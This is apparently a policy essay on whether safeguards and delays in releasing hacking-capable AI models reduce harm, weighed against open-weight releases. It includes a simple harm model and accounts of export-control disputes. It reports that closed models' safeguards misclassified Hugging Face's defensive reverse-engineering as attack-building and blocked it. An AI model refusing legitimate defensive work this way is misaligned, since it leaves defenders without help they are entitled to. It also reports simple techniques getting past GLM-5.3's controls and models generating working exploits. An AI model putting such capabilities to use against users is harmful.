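Suppose defenders need *T* months to protect themselves against a new ability, and that the damage misuse can do falls steadily from *H* a month to nothing over that time. If anyone can misuse the ability from the first day, the total harm is *HT*/2. Now suppose that safeguards block all misuse until an open model arrives after a lag of *L* months, and that defenders work throughout. Misuse then starts at a rate of *H*(1 − *L*/*T*) and lasts for the remaining *T* − *L* months, so the total is *H*(*T* − *L*)²/2*T*. Dividing by the first total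 and subtracting from 1 gives

share of harm averted = 1 − (1 − *L*/*T*)².

| Time defenders need | Lag of half a month | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8% | 56% | 83% |
| 36 months | 3% | 21% | 35% |

*These are illustrations, not estimates. Real safeguards leak, and real defenders do not improve at a steady rate.*

The delay before open models gain a dangerous ability helps a lot if defenders act quickly, but fairly little if they are slow. It helps even if it ends before they finish their work, because the ability would do the most damage in the first months.

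Defenders got a good deal done in the first five months of Anthropic's head start. The company limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But somebody still has to write a repair for each flaw, and users have to install it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security repairs that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. In such cases attackers can use the repair to locate the flaw, so a slow update can undo part of what the defenders gained.

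Z.ai also used delay, which matches the first column of the table. When it announced GLM-5.3, it held back the model's files for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Anthropic's tests suggest the controls were still weak. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

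The calculation also assumes that defenders start work when the closed model appears. Alexander doubts this, because he thinks the public hates preparing for a threat but loves reacting once it has arrived. If defenders do nothing until the first serious attack, the lag postpones the harm without reducing it. Requiring leading developers to give hospitals, software makers and government agencies early access would address this better than only requiring them to refuse harmful requests.

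### Refusals that stopped defenders

Safeguards can also hinder the people under attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff wanted to reverse-engineer the attackers' programs. CBS News reports that safeguards in closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified this work as an attempt to build an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used the open-weights model GLM-5.2 instead (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026).

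The formula leaves out the share of harm, *d*, that refusals stop defenders from preventing. Refusals prevent a share *k* × *w*, so the net benefit is *k* × *w* − *d*. In the mostly determined population, safeguards avert only 24% of the harm once an open equivalent appears, so they would do more harm than good if *d* were above 24%. Nothing suggests *d* is that high, and defenders can also use open models, as Hugging Face did. Refusals hinder defenders most during the lag, when the only model good enough to help may be one that refuses.

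Programmes like Glasswing reduce the loss for organisations that join before they need help, but do less for a company that has not applied when it discovers an attack. Refusals also send lawful users to open models, much as age checks sent law-abiding adults to sites without them. As security teams rely more on open models, more companies will host and improve them.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concludes more broadly that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than the organisations they attack. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle the disagreement, because the company knows more about AI than almost any other victim would. A hospital with two IT staff could not have set up its own copy of GLM-5.2 during an attack.

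### The dispute over open weights

Twenty-five companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter on 24 July 2026 asking Washington not to crack down on open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them (Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). The list later grew past 100. CBS News names Google among the later signatories, and Astral Codex Ten names OpenAI.

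The signatories accepted that open models have "real and distinct risks" but argued against prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The Hugging Face case supports them, but their argument is strongest for an ability that attackers already have, since a ban would then mostly take it away from defenders. When only closed models have the ability, releasing an open model that has it gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time, and defenders lose the time they would have had to prepare.

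Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days. He rejected the idea that open models make safeguards easier to develop, writing that "it seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". His main objection is that a developer that publishes a model can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or stop misuse (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). Anthropic says it supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities. Alexander notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's support may soon cover few of the best ones.

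Both sides have money at stake. Restrictions on open models would help Anthropic keep customers. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety end up protecting the largest firms. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Amodei's point that a developer can't recall a published model is true whoever benefits from it, and so is the signatories' point that defenders need good tools.

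The American government has been harder on China than on open models in general. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said that Chinese models must meet the same standards as American ones. Axios pointed out that detailed safety standards for American models did not exist yet. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for checking the hacking risk of new models applied to certain closed models and reportedly left out open ones. The firms that take part are therefore loosely bound by a scheme that doesn't apply to the open models their users could switch to.

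Export law has had a similar result. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality at login, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Similarly, CompuServe blocked discussion groups for all its customers in 1995 because it could not block them for Germans alone. Khawam, writing in *Lawfare*, thinks export controls can still reduce the risks from open models, but "only at the right chokepoints", because a developer cannot control a model it has published.

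Kristian Stout, writing on the blog Truth on the Market, doubts that the law could restrict the models themselves. Putting a Chinese company on the export blacklist restricts what Americans may sell to it, but does not stop an American from downloading its free model. Freely published software generally falls outside the export rules. A president might instead use the emergency-powers law, but it exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

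Stout proposes that governments police access to models instead. The companies that run a model can see new accounts, payments and suspicious patterns of use, so they can stop abuse at the least expense. He adds that laboratories should show they can contain their own agents before asking anyone to restrict open models. His proposal would work for closed services and for clouds that host open models, but not for people who run models on their own machines.

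But it could affect that person indirectly by making the lag longer. If followers catch up partly by copying the leaders' answers, a leader that detects fraudulent accounts sooner will slow them down. The Decoder suggests that this copying, known as distillation, may also explain why Kimi K3 trails the American leaders so badly at hacking. This would make sense if a model trained on Claude's answers learns little from the requests Claude refuses. A closed model's refusals would then slow the spread of an ability to other models, as well as withholding it from the service's own users. The size of this effect is unknown because it is still disputed how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation.

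Casper takes a position between the two camps. He thinks open models help enormously with safety research and with spreading power more widely, and he expects them to keep coming. He therefore looks for safeguards that still work after a model is published. The most promising is to leave dangerous material, such as detailed information about biological hazards, out of the training data, because removing a model's refusals doesn't expose information it never learned. In one study this made a model about ten times as resistant to tampering as earlier methods had. The method was still at an early stage in late 2025, and it is harder to apply to hacking, since much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming. It also requires developers of open models to adopt it voluntarily or a law that can bind them.

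Alexander is neutral and would rather wait. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking and cause billions of dollars of damage, after which governments will ban the models in a panic. Campaigning for a ban now would fail, he argues, and use up influence that people worried about AI need for other things. He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects a small attack at the earlier stage to be enough to make governments act. He concedes that nobody may attempt an attack between those two stages, because such attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast.

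A ban after the first disaster would also come too late for the model that caused it, because people would already have downloaded it and their copies would still work. The ban could stop developers from publishing better models, which would help a lot if each new model were much more dangerous than the last, but much less if the published one were already good enough for attackers' purposes.
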